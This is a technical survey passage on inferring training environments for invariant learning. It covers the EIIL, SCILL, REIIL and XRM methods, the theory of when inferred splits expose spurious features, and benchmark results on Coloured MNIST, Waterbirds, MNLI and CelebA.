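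The Waterbirds experiments reused settings that Sagawa and colleagues had chosen on a validation set with many more mismatched backgrounds than the training set. Training ran for the full 300 epochs, without early stopping, to limit further influence from those data. The Coloured MNIST experiments reused published IRM settings, which also carry information about the test set if they were originally chosen by test accuracy.

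Ahmed and colleagues measured how much such information helps by choosing hyperparameters on three kinds of validation sets: those with both unseen and swapped backgrounds, those with only unseen backgrounds, and those with only the usual ones. For each kind, the table shows the best method's accuracy on swapped backgrounds. The best method was PGI in most cases.

| Backgrounds in the validation data | Digits (%) | Objects on colours (%) | Objects on scenes (%) |
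|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen and swapped | 98.5 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| Unseen only | 97.5 | 38.9 | 35.9 |
| Usual only | 58.2 | 10.5 | 31.9 |
| ERM | 38.7 | 1.1 | 29.2 |

Without any shifted validation data, the best method still beat ERM on all three datasets, but most of the gain disappeared. Using validation images with unseen backgrounds recovered much of it, even though these images did not reproduce the shift in the test set. The results still depended on some group information, because Ahmed and colleagues had tuned the inference step on 20 validation images per class with known groups.

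### Weaknesses of the IRMv1 penalty

A correct split does not guarantee that the learner will find the invariant feature. The proof that IRM finds it relies on restrictive assumptions, such as linear data and many environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski found nonlinear datasets on which the IRMv1 penalty has several optima, some of them not invariant. According to Mishra and Liu, that paper and work by Kamath and colleagues show that IRM fails when the test data are not similar enough to the training environments.

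On coloured MNIST with 5% label noise, one false optimum is a classifier that always predicts the class suggested by shape, with 99.3% confidence if colour suggests the same class and 71% if it doesn't. It uses colour and violates the environment invariance constraint, yet its IRMv1 penalty is zero, up to rounding, in every environment, regardless of how often colour matches the label. Rescaling all the outputs would not lower the loss, because overconfidence on some images exactly balances underconfidence on others.

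In the supplied environments, this classifier's average loss is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for a classifier that uses only shape. IRMv1 therefore prefers it for every penalty weight. On an agreement split with equal weights, its loss rises to 0.32 and the shape classifier wins. So the inferred environments can help where the penalty alone fails, although at this noise level they require a reference model that relies on colour, which ERM would not provide. (Solutions of this kind exist only below about 8% label noise, so they do not affect the standard task.)

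Memorization is a problem for every objective discussed here. A network that fits all its training examples with high confidence has almost no IRMv1 penalty, and it has nearly zero loss and the same average predictions for each class in both environments. This is true even if it memorizes the examples where the spurious feature doesn't match the label and uses that feature for everything else. EIIL came close to fitting every example on Waterbirds, with a training accuracy of 99.6%. Unless regularization prevents the network from fitting the exceptions, the objectives can only affect which features it learns before it fits them.

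There may also be a computational limit. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, constructed data whose environments contain enough information to identify the invariant feature, but finding it efficiently appears to be hard. Each input has many ordinary features and one spurious feature, whose relation to the label changes between environments. A hidden combination of a few ordinary features predicts the label equally well in every environment. Comparing the environments easily exposes the spurious feature. The difficulty is finding the hidden combination among the many that are just as stable but predict nothing.

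Exhaustive search can find the invariant predictor from a number of samples polynomial in the size of the problem, but it takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that found the predictor would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume is hard. They don't derive this assumption from better-established ones. The result concerns the worst case and covers only environments that are supplied rather than inferred. It holds even with two environments, so a good split of the data would not by itself remove the difficulty.

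Their statistical results are more favourable to environment inference. Suppose the data have $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments. In a linear model where the environments change only how the spurious features depend on the label, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features differ between environments once the invariant ones are known. Doubling this difference cuts the required number of samples to a quarter, whereas doubling the number of environments only halves it. In a simulation, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that the learner identified from 20% to 100%. A few very different environments can thus be worth more than many similar ones, which supports the aim of searching for the split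 with the greatest contrast.

The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction. Guaranteeing this in their model takes at least $d-k+1$ environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. EIIL always produces two, which is enough for a single spurious dimension. With more spurious dimensions, two environments no longer guarantee that the invariant features are identifiable, though they may still be if the spurious features change in a structured way.

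## Several spurious features and unequal label proportions

A reference model that relies only on spurious features can still produce a bad split. The argument for the agreement split assumed equal class proportions in both environments and a single spurious feature with two values, as does Creager's statement of the claim in his thesis. Many datasets violate these assumptions. A photograph can have both a background and a watermark that correlate with the label, and a reference model can make far more errors on one class than on another. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, derived two conditions that inferred environments must meet and showed that EIIL's environments can violate both.

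### Falsity exposure and label balance

Let $z$ stand for all the spurious features together, $v$ for the invariant feature and $y$ for the label. The analysis makes three assumptions:

- A model can recover both $v$ and $z$ from the input.
- The two kinds of feature are independent given the label, $v \perp z \mid y$, as on Coloured MNIST.
- The environments depend only on $z$ and $y$. An error split satisfies this if the reference model uses only spurious features.

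The falsity exposure condition concerns every function $h$ of the spurious features:

$$P(y \mid h(z), e) = P(y \mid h(z), e') \ \text{ for all } e, e' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad P(y \mid h(z)) = P(y).$$

In words, if some function of the spurious features looks invariant across the environments, it must be useless for predicting the label.

When the condition fails, some $h(z)$ predicts the label and has the same relation to it in every environment. Chen and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier then uses $h(z)$ together with $v$. The proof rests on Bayes' rule. Under the assumptions above,

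$$P(y \mid v, h(z), e) \propto P(v \mid y)\, P(y \mid h(z), e).$$

Neither factor on the right changes with the environment, so the pair of features satisfies the environment invariance constraint. The pair also gives a lower loss than $v$ alone, so the learner selects it. The resulting classifier becomes unreliable once the relation between $z$ and the label changes.

Label balance requires the ratio of any two labels to be the same in every environment:

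$$\frac{P(y \mid e)}{P(y' \mid e)} = \frac{P(y \mid e')}{P(y' \mid e')}.$$

The proof that this is necessary starts from a definition. A classifier $f$ is spurious-free if, among examples with the same label, the distribution of its outputs does not depend on $z$. For such a classifier, the odds of label $y$ against $y'$ at output $a$ are

$$\frac{P(y \mid f=a, e)}{P(y' \mid f=a, e)} = \frac{P(f=a \mid y)}{P(f=a \mid y')} \cdot \frac{P(y \mid e)}{P(y' \mid e)}.$$

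The environment invariance constraint requires the left side to be the same in every environment. The first ratio on the right is already the same because the classifier is spurious-free, so the label ratio must be the same too. If the label ratio differs between environments, no spurious-free classifier can satisfy the constraint.

The theorem has an unstated exception, because its argument requires an output that can occur with both labels. A feature that fully determines the label is spurious-free and satisfies the constraint whatever the label proportions, so label balance matters only when the invariant feature is imperfect or the labels are noisy.

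A split can meet both conditions without being useful. Splitting by class, for example, gives the learner no basis for preferring shape to colour. It still meets both conditions as written, because the label-balance condition exempts labels with zero probability in an environment, and no function of $z$ looks invariant across the split.

### A second spurious feature

Chen and colleagues prove that the error split can violate falsity exposure when there are two spurious features (Proposition 4.5). In this case, both spurious features are binary, and one matches the label more often than the other. Given the label, they are independent of each other and of the invariant feature.

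A reference model that combines the two features predicts the same labels as a model using only the stronger one, for the same reason as in the earlier mixtures of shape and colour. It therefore misclassifies the examples where the stronger feature disagrees with the label. The weaker feature is independent of the stronger one given the label, so it is equally reliable in both environments.

They built a dataset to test this, patched Coloured MNIST. Each digit has a colour and also a small black square, which sits in the top left corner for patch code 1 and in the bottom right corner for patch code 0. In training, colour matches the label 90% of the time and the patch 70%. Label noise is 25%, as in the standard task. The ideal error split looks like this:

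| | Environment 1 (colour right) | Environment 2 (colour wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training images | 90% | 10% |
| Colour matches the label | 100% | 0% |
| Patch matches the label | 70% | 70% |
| Shape matches the label | 75% | 75% |

The patch satisfies the invariance constraint just as shape does, so raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ cannot stop the model from using the patch.

The failure depends on one feature outweighing the others. Suppose instead that three independent spurious features each match the label 80% of the time, and the reference model predicts by their majority vote. Each feature then matches the label in 86% of the model's correct predictions and 31% of its errors, so the split exposes all three. The split does not expose a spurious feature that is too weak ever to change the reference model's prediction.

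### Unequal label proportions

For an error split, label balance has a simple meaning. If class $y$ makes up a share $\pi_y$ of the data and the reference model classifies a fraction $a_y$ of it correctly, the ratios of two classes in the two environments are

$$\frac{\pi_y\, a_y}{\pi_{y'}\, a_{y'}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\pi_y (1-a_y)}{\pi_{y'} (1-a_{y'})}.$$

The label proportions in the two environments are equal exactly when the reference model is equally accurate on both classes. Unequal class sizes alone don't make them differ. On Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, but the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs of each class. Splitting the photographs perfectly by whether the background matches the bird would therefore give 3.31 landbirds per waterbird in one environment and 3.29 in the other.

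MNLI is a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Classifiers trained on it tend to predict "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. Chen and colleagues ran EIIL's inference step on MNLI and counted the labels in the two resulting environments. One had 2.87 examples with label 0 for each example with label 1, and the other had 0.17.

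Errors that fall mostly on one class would explain such a gap. For example, if the two labels are equally common and the examples are split by whether the reference model classifies them correctly, a model that is right on 88% of the examples with label 0 and 31% of those with label 1 produces these ratios.

The effect on an invariant feature can be large. If a feature value is three times as likely under label 0 as under label 1, then among examples with these two labels, the odds of label 0 given that value are $3 \times 2.87 = 8.6$ in the first environment (a probability of about 0.90) and $3 \times 0.17 = 0.51$ in the second (about 0.34). The feature value is still three times as likely under label 0 in both environments, but the probability of label 0 given that value differs between them. The feature therefore violates the environment invariance constraint, and an invariant learner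 may discard it.

### The SCILL method

Chen and colleagues propose a replacement for EIIL's split, which they call SCILL (spurious-correlation-strata invariant learning with label balancing). It keeps the reference model but groups examples by its output, without looking at whether the prediction was right. With two classes, the procedure is:

1. Run the reference model on every training example and store its output. Put all the examples in one stratum.
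2. Within a stratum, compare the model's log-odds for examples with label 0 and examples with label 1, using a two-sample t-statistic.
3. If the statistic exceeds a threshold (10 in the main experiments), divide the stratum at the median output and test both halves.
4. Stop when no stratum exceeds the threshold. The model's output then says little about the label within any stratum.
5. Weight each example in stratum $s$ by $P(y)/P(y \mid s)$, which gives every stratum the same label proportions.
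6. Train a new model on the weighted examples, with an invariance penalty across the strata.

With more than two classes, other standard tests replace the t-test. The splitting rule comes from work on propensity scores, which statisticians use to compare treated and untreated patients who had similar chances of being treated.

On patched Coloured MNIST, the ideal strata would be the four combinations of colour and patch. Among images whose colour and patch are both associated with label 1, about 95% have that label. SCILL gives each remaining image about 21 times the weight of an image with label 1, so colour and patch no longer predict the label.

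Chen and colleagues prove that SCILL's best classifier is spurious-free if the reference model uses only spurious features and fits them optimally. Their proof also treats all feature combinations with the same label probabilities as equally common, which need not be true. A shorter argument avoids this. Within an ideal stratum, $z$ and $y$ are independent, so the weighted distribution is

$$\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid s)}\, P(v \mid y)\, P(z, y \mid s) = P(v \mid y)\, P(y)\, P(z \mid s).$$

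The spurious features appear only in the last factor, which does not involve the label. The best prediction is therefore $P(y \mid v)$ in every stratum. A classifier that predicts this has the lowest weighted loss, and its IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are both zero. As with the agreement split on Coloured MNIST, the weights are enough without the penalty in the ideal case.

The t-test is a rough way to find such strata because its statistic grows with the number of examples. With equal numbers in both classes, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations exceeds a threshold of 10 among 50,000 examples, but a difference of up to 0.63 stays within it among 1,000. Small strata can therefore pass the test even when the reference model's output is still clearly related to the label.

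### Results on patched Coloured MNIST

In the test set, colour and patch each match the label half the time. A classifier that uses only shape would score 75% in both training and testing. The experiments used three rules for choosing hyperparameters and stopping points:

- The ordinary rule uses held-out data from the training distribution.
- The oracle rule uses held-out data from the test distribution.
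- The reweighted rule assigns held-out training data to the inferred groups and applies the training weights, so it needs no test data.

Each cell below gives accuracy on ordinary validation data, then on test data, for methods with the IRM penalty. The last four rows are ablations.

| Method | Ordinary rule (%) | Oracle rule (%) | Reweighted rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.2 / 50.6 | 90.0 / 54.5 | not applicable |
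| EIIL | 90.2 / 50.6 | 78.0 / 63.6 | 69.8 / 51.0 |
| SCILL | 79.7 / 62.5 | 71.5 / 67.5 | 71.5 / 67.5 |
| Perfect majority/minority split | 90.2 / 50.7 | 80.1 / 63.9 | 90.2 / 50.7 |
| SCILL, exact spurious predictor | 82.6 / 61.1 | 74.5 / 70.2 | 72.3 / 70.9 |
| The same, with unbalanced weights | 84.4 / 58.8 | 79.3 / 59.4 | 66.1 / 56.2 |
| SCILL without weights | 90.3 / 51.0 | 90.1 / 53.5 | 90.3 / 50.9 |

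SCILL beat EIIL under every rule. It also did so with the three other penalties Chen and colleagues tried: V-REx, PGI and one that compares the whole distribution of outputs within each class. The advantage was 8 to 12 points under the ordinary rule, 2 to 4 under the oracle rule and 15 to 17 under the reweighted one.

The reweighted rule assigns each validation example to the group whose average reference output is nearest its own. This suits SCILL, whose strata are defined by that output, better than EIIL, whose environments also depend on the label. On this dataset, the average output should be about the same in both EIIL environments. For the perfect split, the reweighted rule gave exactly the same accuracies as the ordinary rule.

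EIIL's results under the reweighted rule nevertheless show the predicted failure most clearly. With each of the four penalties, its accuracy was about 70% in validation and between 50.6% and 52.7% at test. A classifier that uses only the patch would score 70% in validation and 50% at test, so the learner seems to have stopped using colour but still relied on the patch.

The oracle results need another explanation. Shape always outweighs the patch when the two disagree, so a classifier using both can reach at most 75% in validation. EIIL reached 77% to 80% with the four penalties, so it must still have been using colour, the feature that its split does expose. The perfect split did no better than EIIL's own (63.9% and 63.6% at test), so errors in the inference step were not the main cause. The network may have memorized many of the 5,000 images with misleading colours.

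SCILL with an exact spurious predictor scores 70.2%, compared with 63.9% for the perfect split. Chen and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that falsity exposure matters. The gap shows that the strata work better, but the proposition by itself doesn't predict any loss of accuracy here, because an ideal classifier that kept the patch would still follow shape whenever the two disagree and score 75% at test.

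To test label balance, they halved the estimated share of class 0 when computing the weights. Test accuracy under the oracle rule fell from 70.2% to 59.4%. Dividing the share by 1.2 instead gave 65.4%. The experiment tests label balance only if the estimated share of class 1 rose to compensate. Otherwise, class 0 counted double in every stratum and the label ratios stayed equal across strata. Removing the weights reduced SCILL's accuracy to about that of ERM. An ablation that removed the penalty but kept the weights would show whether SCILL needs invariant learning, but the paper doesn't include one.

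Thresholds of 10, 15 and 20 produced between six and nine strata and similar accuracies, while a threshold of 5 produced 15 strata and an accuracy of only 58.8% under the oracle rule. The number of strata alone cannot explain the lower accuracy, since a rule based on p-values produced 23 strata and reached 66.8%.

### From MNLI to HANS

The second experiment trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs constructed so that shared words no longer predict the label. The reference model used only hand-picked spurious features, such as the fraction of shared words, and was not an ERM network.

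| Method (IRM penalty where one applies) | Ordinary rule (%) | Oracle rule (%) | Reweighted rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9 ± 3.0 | 64.9 ± 3.0 | not applicable |
| EIIL | 65.4 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | 65.4 ± 0.9 |
| EIIL with label-balancing weights | 63.9 ± 1.2 | 63.9 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 0.3 |
| SCILL without weights | 64.3 ± 0.7 | 65.9 ± 0.1 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| SCILL | 69.1 ± 1.8 | 68.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 1.3 |

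SCILL gained about four points over ERM on HANS but lost just over one point on MNLI, while EIIL gained almost nothing. Neither balancing the labels in EIIL's environments nor using SCILL's strata without weights helped. The improvement required combining the strata with the weights, as expected from the two conditions.

Most of the gain probably comes from the weights. Chen and colleagues tried penalty coefficients of at most 0.01 on this task, so the IRM penalty could not have had much influence. They also quote published results for two methods that use the same reference model to adjust the training loss directly, without groups. These methods reached 69.2 ± 2.6% and 69.1 ± 1.2% under the ordinary rule. SCILL reached 68.6% to 69.7% across its four penalties, so the differences are within the noise. In this experiment, SCILL improves on EIIL but has no clear advantage over simpler ways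 of using a biased reference model.

### What SCILL requires of the reference model

SCILL's guarantee requires a reference model that uses no invariant feature, and in one respect SCILL is more sensitive to this requirement than EIIL. Suppose the reference model on Coloured MNIST combines shape and colour with the right confidence. It then gives each of the four combinations of shape and colour a different output, and ideal strata would separate them. Both features are constant within a stratum, so after weighting, neither predicts the label. SCILL would therefore remove the invariant signal along with the spurious one. In the standard task, EIIL's error split would still follow colour and leave the signal from shape intact.

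On patched Coloured MNIST, the reference model was an ordinary ERM network and may have used shape. Under the oracle rule, SCILL reached 67.5% with this reference model, compared with 70.2% with the exact spurious predictor. The drop was small, perhaps because nine strata are too coarse to remove much of the shape information. Making the reference model rely more purely on spurious features is therefore at least as important for SCILL as for EIIL.

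Chen and colleagues call the independence of $v$ and $z$ given the label their most central assumption. When it fails, a split can make the invariant feature look unstable, as in the earlier example where colour and shape were wrong on the same examples. They leave open whether inferred groups can still work in such cases.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) describes a simpler way to deal with label proportions. The method splits each of EIIL's two environments by label and scores a trained model by its worst accuracy across the four resulting parts. Each part contains only one class, so label proportions no longer affect the comparison. However, this does not expose a weaker spurious feature. On patched Coloured MNIST, the patch would match the label in 70% of the images in each of the four parts.

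### When a leftover spurious feature causes errors

A classifier can depend on a spurious feature without making more mistakes because of it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives a rule for when this dependence causes mistakes. The paper's setting is slightly different because its method edits training images, for example by replacing backgrounds, until chosen features no longer predict the label. The rule carries over because equal weighting of an ideal agreement split also stops the strongest spurious feature from predicting the label.

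In the linear model that Alavi analyses, each feature contributes its log-odds to the prediction. If the invariant feature is right with probability $p$ and leftover spurious feature $j$ matches the label with probability $\rho_j$, the classifier handles every combination of misleading features correctly exactly when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} > \sum_{j} \ln\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}.$$

This condition applies when the classes are balanced and the invariant feature is correct for the example. If the classes are unbalanced, the right side also includes the log-odds of the more common class.

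On patched Coloured MNIST, shape contributes 1.10 to the log-odds and the patch contributes 0.85, so in theory the leftover patch cannot override shape. A second, independent patch of the same reliability would raise the patches' total to 1.69, and the classifier would then misclassify images where both patches indicate the wrong label.

Removing one spurious feature can also make some examples harder. When an image has a misleading watermark but a background that matches its label, the background helps the model classify the image correctly. Without the background, the model may predict the wrong label from the watermark. Alavi tested this on bird photographs in which the background matched the label 95% of the time and a watermark matched it 90%. The table gives test accuracy over five runs.

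| Features made uninformative by editing | Only the watermark misleads (%) | Only the background misleads (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background | 93.5 | not given | 93.4 |
| Watermark | not given | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

Removing only the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on images where only the watermark misleads, but raised worst-group accuracy by almost 27 points. An error split that exposes only the strongest spurious feature can therefore still be worthwhile if the invariant feature outweighs the remaining spurious ones.

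Just Train Twice, which also splits by error, had a similarly mixed result on UrbanCars, a set of car images with a spurious background and a spurious second object. Alavi reports that it reached 71.2% worst-group accuracy with group labels for validation, against 20.0% for ERM and 80.5% for GroupDRO. The method closed the accuracy gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points.

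## Ways to make the reference model rely more on the spurious feature

EIIL and SCILL both work best with a reference model that uses only spurious features, but ordinary training (ERM) rarely produces one. The network usually learns some of the invariant feature too, and it can memorize the exceptions to the spurious correlation, which it must misclassify for the error split to work. Several research groups have therefore tried to make the reference model more biased by changing its training data, loss, labels or inputs. Most of these changes strengthen whatever the network learns first, so they help only if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the invariant one.

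### Repeating the inference step

Mishra and Liu's REIIL (repeated environment inference for invariant learning) repeats EIIL's inference step. It first splits the data with an ERM reference model, as EIIL does. It then trains a new ERM model on only the larger environment and uses that model to split the data again. Performance usually levelled off within nine rounds.

The larger environment mostly contains examples that the previous reference model classified correctly. If that model relied mainly on the background, few examples in this environment have a background that doesn't match their label. The next reference model, trained only on this environment, is therefore less likely to learn other features, and it cannot memorize the exceptions that were left out.

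Mishra and Liu assume that the spurious feature carries more information about the label than the invariant one. Under this assumption, they conjecture that some reference model splits the data so that the difference is at least as large in the larger environment as in the pooled data. They use ERM to approximate that model. Standard Coloured MNIST fits the conjecture. In the pooled data, colour carries 0.39 bits of information about the label and shape carries 0.19. After an ideal agreement split, colour carries 1 bit in the larger environment, while shape still carries 0.19.

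With 5% label noise, the same process favours shape. Shape carries 0.71 bits, so the first reference model relies on it. In the larger environment, shape carries a full bit while colour stays at 0.39, so the second reference model relies on shape even more. Repeating the process can therefore strengthen a reference model's reliance on the spurious feature if it already relies mostly on that feature, but it can't correct a model that starts with the wrong one.

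The rounds can also stall, because a reference model that fits every example in the larger environment and misclassifies the rest produces the same split again. In these experiments, training accuracy was always close to 100% in the larger environment, so exceptions that the network has memorized may stay in it.

Mishra and Liu tested REIIL on three versions of their digits with photographic backgrounds. The rankings below come from their accuracy charts.

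| Version | Images with a replaced background (two environments) | Possible replacements for each digit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1% and 2% | Eight | REIIL clearly beats EIIL; ERM beats IRM |
| II | 1% and 2% | One | Similar to version I |
| III | 10% and 20% | Eight | ERM is best, followed by IRM, REIIL and EIIL |

In version I, the share of exceptions in the smaller environment rose from round to round and the reference model's accuracy there fell, so the splits were improving as intended. On Coloured MNIST, the gain in accuracy was insignificant because ERM already relies almost entirely on colour, but the results varied less between runs.

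The stated assumption does not explain this pattern. None of the three versions has label noise, so the digit's shape carries all 3.32 bits of information about the label. The background carries less, about 3.16 bits in version I and 2.26 in version III. The assumption is therefore false in all three versions, including the one that Mishra and Liu consider strong support for it. REIIL probably worked in version I because a network learns ten fixed backgrounds more easily than ten handwritten digits, and images whose background didn't match their label were too rare to make it learn the digits, whereas in version III they were common enough.

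REIIL had a lower test error than EIIL in all eight versions of the artificial regression task, and a lower error than ERM in seven. But it recovered the causal weights better than EIIL in only three versions, equally well in two and worse in three. Lower test error therefore did not show that REIIL had found the invariant features.

### Generalized cross-entropy

Another approach changes the loss so that the reference model gives up on examples it finds difficult. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, generalized cross-entropy is

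$$\mathrm{GCE}_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$. The gradients of the two losses differ by a single factor:

$$\nabla\, \mathrm{GCE}_q = p_y^{\,q}\; \nabla(-\ln p_y).$$

At $q = 0.7$, an example keeps 93% of its usual gradient if the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 4% if that probability is 1%. Early in training, a network learns to classify the examples that follow an easy pattern, and the exceptions then lose most of their influence on training.

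Generalized cross-entropy does not change which feature an ideal classifier prefers. For any combination of features, the predicted odds that minimize it are the true odds raised to the power $1/(1-q)$, so the more likely label stays the more likely one. The error split is therefore the same as with ordinary cross-entropy, and any benefit must come from the order in which a real network learns the features.

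On Coloured MNIST, for example, a classifier that uses only colour settles at 99.7% confidence under generalized cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$, compared with 85% under ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient towards also using shape is then about 50 times smaller than under ordinary cross-entropy, whatever the label noise. With plain gradient descent, a network that has learned colour first will therefore take much longer to switch to shape, even where shape is the better predictor. If shape were easier to learn, the loss would slow the switch to colour in the same way.

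Learning from Failure trains its biased network with this loss, and Creager and colleagues found the method very sensitive to $q$. With the default $q = 0.7$, the method learned the opposite of the colour. With $q$ close to zero, the debiased network reached 96.6% training accuracy, so it must have memorized many images.

To infer environments, one trains the reference model with this loss and then splits the data by the model's errors. A stricter variant starts with a random half of the data and, after each epoch, keeps for the next epoch only the examples the model classifies correctly. Both this variant and REIIL limit memorization of the exceptions, but in both, the first few epochs determine which examples count as exceptions.

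### XRM

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that earlier methods need a validation set with known environments. These methods keep the reference model from learning too much by training it briefly, making it small or regularizing it strongly, and they need the validation set to decide how much to limit it. On Waterbirds, stopping training at the best point raised the worst-group accuracy of earlier methods from 68% to 79%, but finding that point requires the labels that environment inference is supposed to replace.

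XRM, short for cross-risk minimization, trains two networks, called twins, and works as follows:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of the twins, which trains on it. The other twin never does.
2. At each step, train both twins on their own examples, with equal weight for each class.
3. Let each twin predict the labels of the other's examples. Replace an example's current label with this prediction with a probability that grows with the prediction's confidence.
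4. Repeat until training converges.
5. Put every example that at least one twin misclassifies in one environment and the rest in the other.

For $n$ classes and a prediction with confidence $p$, the probability in step 3 is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

It is zero for a uniform guess and one for complete certainty. With two classes it equals $2p - 1$.

Each twin trains on only half the data, so it cannot memorize the other half. Holding out data is not enough on its own, because an ERM model correctly classifies about 62% of the rarest Waterbirds group at test, and its held-out errors would therefore miss more than half of that group. The label changes are meant to make the twins misclassify more of these examples.

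On standard Coloured MNIST, suppose both twins use only colour, with the calibrated confidence of 0.85. When an image's colour disagrees with its label, XRM changes the label to match the colour with probability 0.7. After one step, colour matches the current labels for 95.5% of the images, up from 85%. The twins then become more confident in colour, which leads to more label changes, until the labels match the colours completely. If the twins had started by relying on shape, the same process would make the labels match shape instead.

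Pezeshki and colleagues tested this effect on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a piece of clothing in the bottom half. The digit was easier to learn but matched the label in only 99% of the training images, while the clothing always matched. They recorded each network's outputs before and after removing the digit. An ERM network relied mainly on the digit but also used the clothing, while the XRM twins relied almost entirely on the digit. With GroupDRO as the second stage, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% using XRM's environments and 85.3% using the true ones, compared with 50.7% for ERM.

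### Choosing settings without environment labels

XRM chooses the twins' hyperparameter setting that changes the most training labels by the end. It also assigns environments to the validation data, so one can tune the second stage by worst-group accuracy on the inferred groups. This is the basis for the claim that XRM needs no human environment labels for training or validation. The reported test scores still correctly use the true groups.

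The number of label changes is a sensible criterion on Waterbirds because a twin that predicted from the background would change 5% of the labels, while one that classified every bird correctly would change none. Pezeshki and colleagues found that more label changes on this dataset correlated with higher worst-group accuracy in the second stage.

Label noise can make the count misleading. On standard Coloured MNIST, twins that follow colour change 15% of the labels, while twins that follow shape change 25%. The rule would therefore select the shape twins if any setting produced them. It succeeds on this dataset presumably because networks learn colour so easily. Twins that always predict the same class would change even more labels, 50%, but Pezeshki and colleagues discard settings that misclassify an entire class.

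### XRM's results

The next table compares worst-group accuracy with and without environment labels for validation. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Pezeshki and colleagues took most of the figures for other methods from earlier publications, so the training conditions differ.

| Method | Waterbirds, with labels (%) | Waterbirds, without (%) | CelebA, with labels (%) | CelebA, without (%) | MNLI, with labels (%) | MNLI, without (%) |
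|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 66.4 | 47.2 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 53.0 | 70.2 | 57.3 |
| EIIL | 78.7 | 64.5 | 77.8 | 41.7 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 48.3 | 72.6 | 65.1 |
| Bias amplification | – | 89.1 | – | 80.1 | – | 70.8 |
| XRM with GroupDRO | – | 88.1 | – | 89.1 | – | 72.1 |
| GroupDRO, true groups | 86.5 | – | 88.3 | – | 73.4 | – |

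Without validation labels, EIIL falls below ERM on all three datasets, so its gains in the standard comparisons depended on having those labels. XRM comes close to or slightly exceeds GroupDRO with the true groups.

XRM's lead over other label-free methods is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text ranks Just Train Twice second, with an average of 58.9% over these three datasets and CivilComments. But in the accompanying table, bias amplification averages 79.8%, just behind XRM's 80.4%. Bias amplification adds a free variable for each example to absorb what the network learns quickly. It beats XRM by one point on Waterbirds and seven on CivilComments, but trails it by nine on CelebA.

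Pezeshki and colleagues also report an average over seven datasets, in which GroupDRO reaches 78.1% with XRM's environments and 70.1% with the human ones. This lead comes entirely from Coloured MNIST, where GroupDRO reaches 69.7% with XRM's environments and 10.1% with the supplied ones. On the other six, more ordinary benchmarks, GroupDRO does about as well on average with XRM's environments (79.5%) as with the human ones (80.1%), and much better than with class labels alone (70.3%).

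The inferred groups work better with some second-stage methods than with others. On CivilComments, GroupDRO reached 72.2% with them, but a method that discards examples until all groups are the same size reached only 44.6%, compared with 65.4% when it used class labels alone.

XRM always produces two environments, even when the data come from several sources. Pezeshki and colleagues tested it on five DomainBed datasets. For the second stage they used CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's features similar across environments. Accuracy on the hardest test environment averaged 49.4% with XRM's environments, 49.3% with human-labeled ones and 46.7% for ERM. Averaged over all test environments, XRM improved on ERM by only about half as much as the human labels did, mainly because it did worse on DomainNet, the largest dataset.

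XRM takes about as much compute as training one ERM model. A run on Waterbirds took 10 minutes, compared with 20 hours for Learning to Split, a method that searches for the split with the largest generalization error.

### When the invariant feature is the easier one

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the main assumption of their method, XRM, on four versions of Coloured MNIST. They varied which feature was more reliable in training and which one was invariant. In every version, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time at test. XRM used GroupDRO as its second stage.

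| Colour / shape matches in training | Invariant feature | ERM, test (%) | XRM, test (%) | Invariant feature alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% / 75% | Shape | 37 ± 10 | 71 ± 2 | 75 |
| 85% / 75% | Colour | 85 ± 1 | 57 ± 1 | 85 |
| 75% / 85% | Shape | 67 ± 2 | 82 ± 2 | 85 |
| 75% / 85% | Colour | 75 ± 1 | 40 ± 1 | 75 |

XRM beats ERM whenever shape is invariant, even if shape is the better predictor in training. The twins must still have relied on colour in that case, so XRM finds the easier feature rather than the more predictive one. This is an advantage over EIIL, which tends to fail when ERM has learned the invariant feature. When colour is invariant, XRM discards it and does much worse than ERM.

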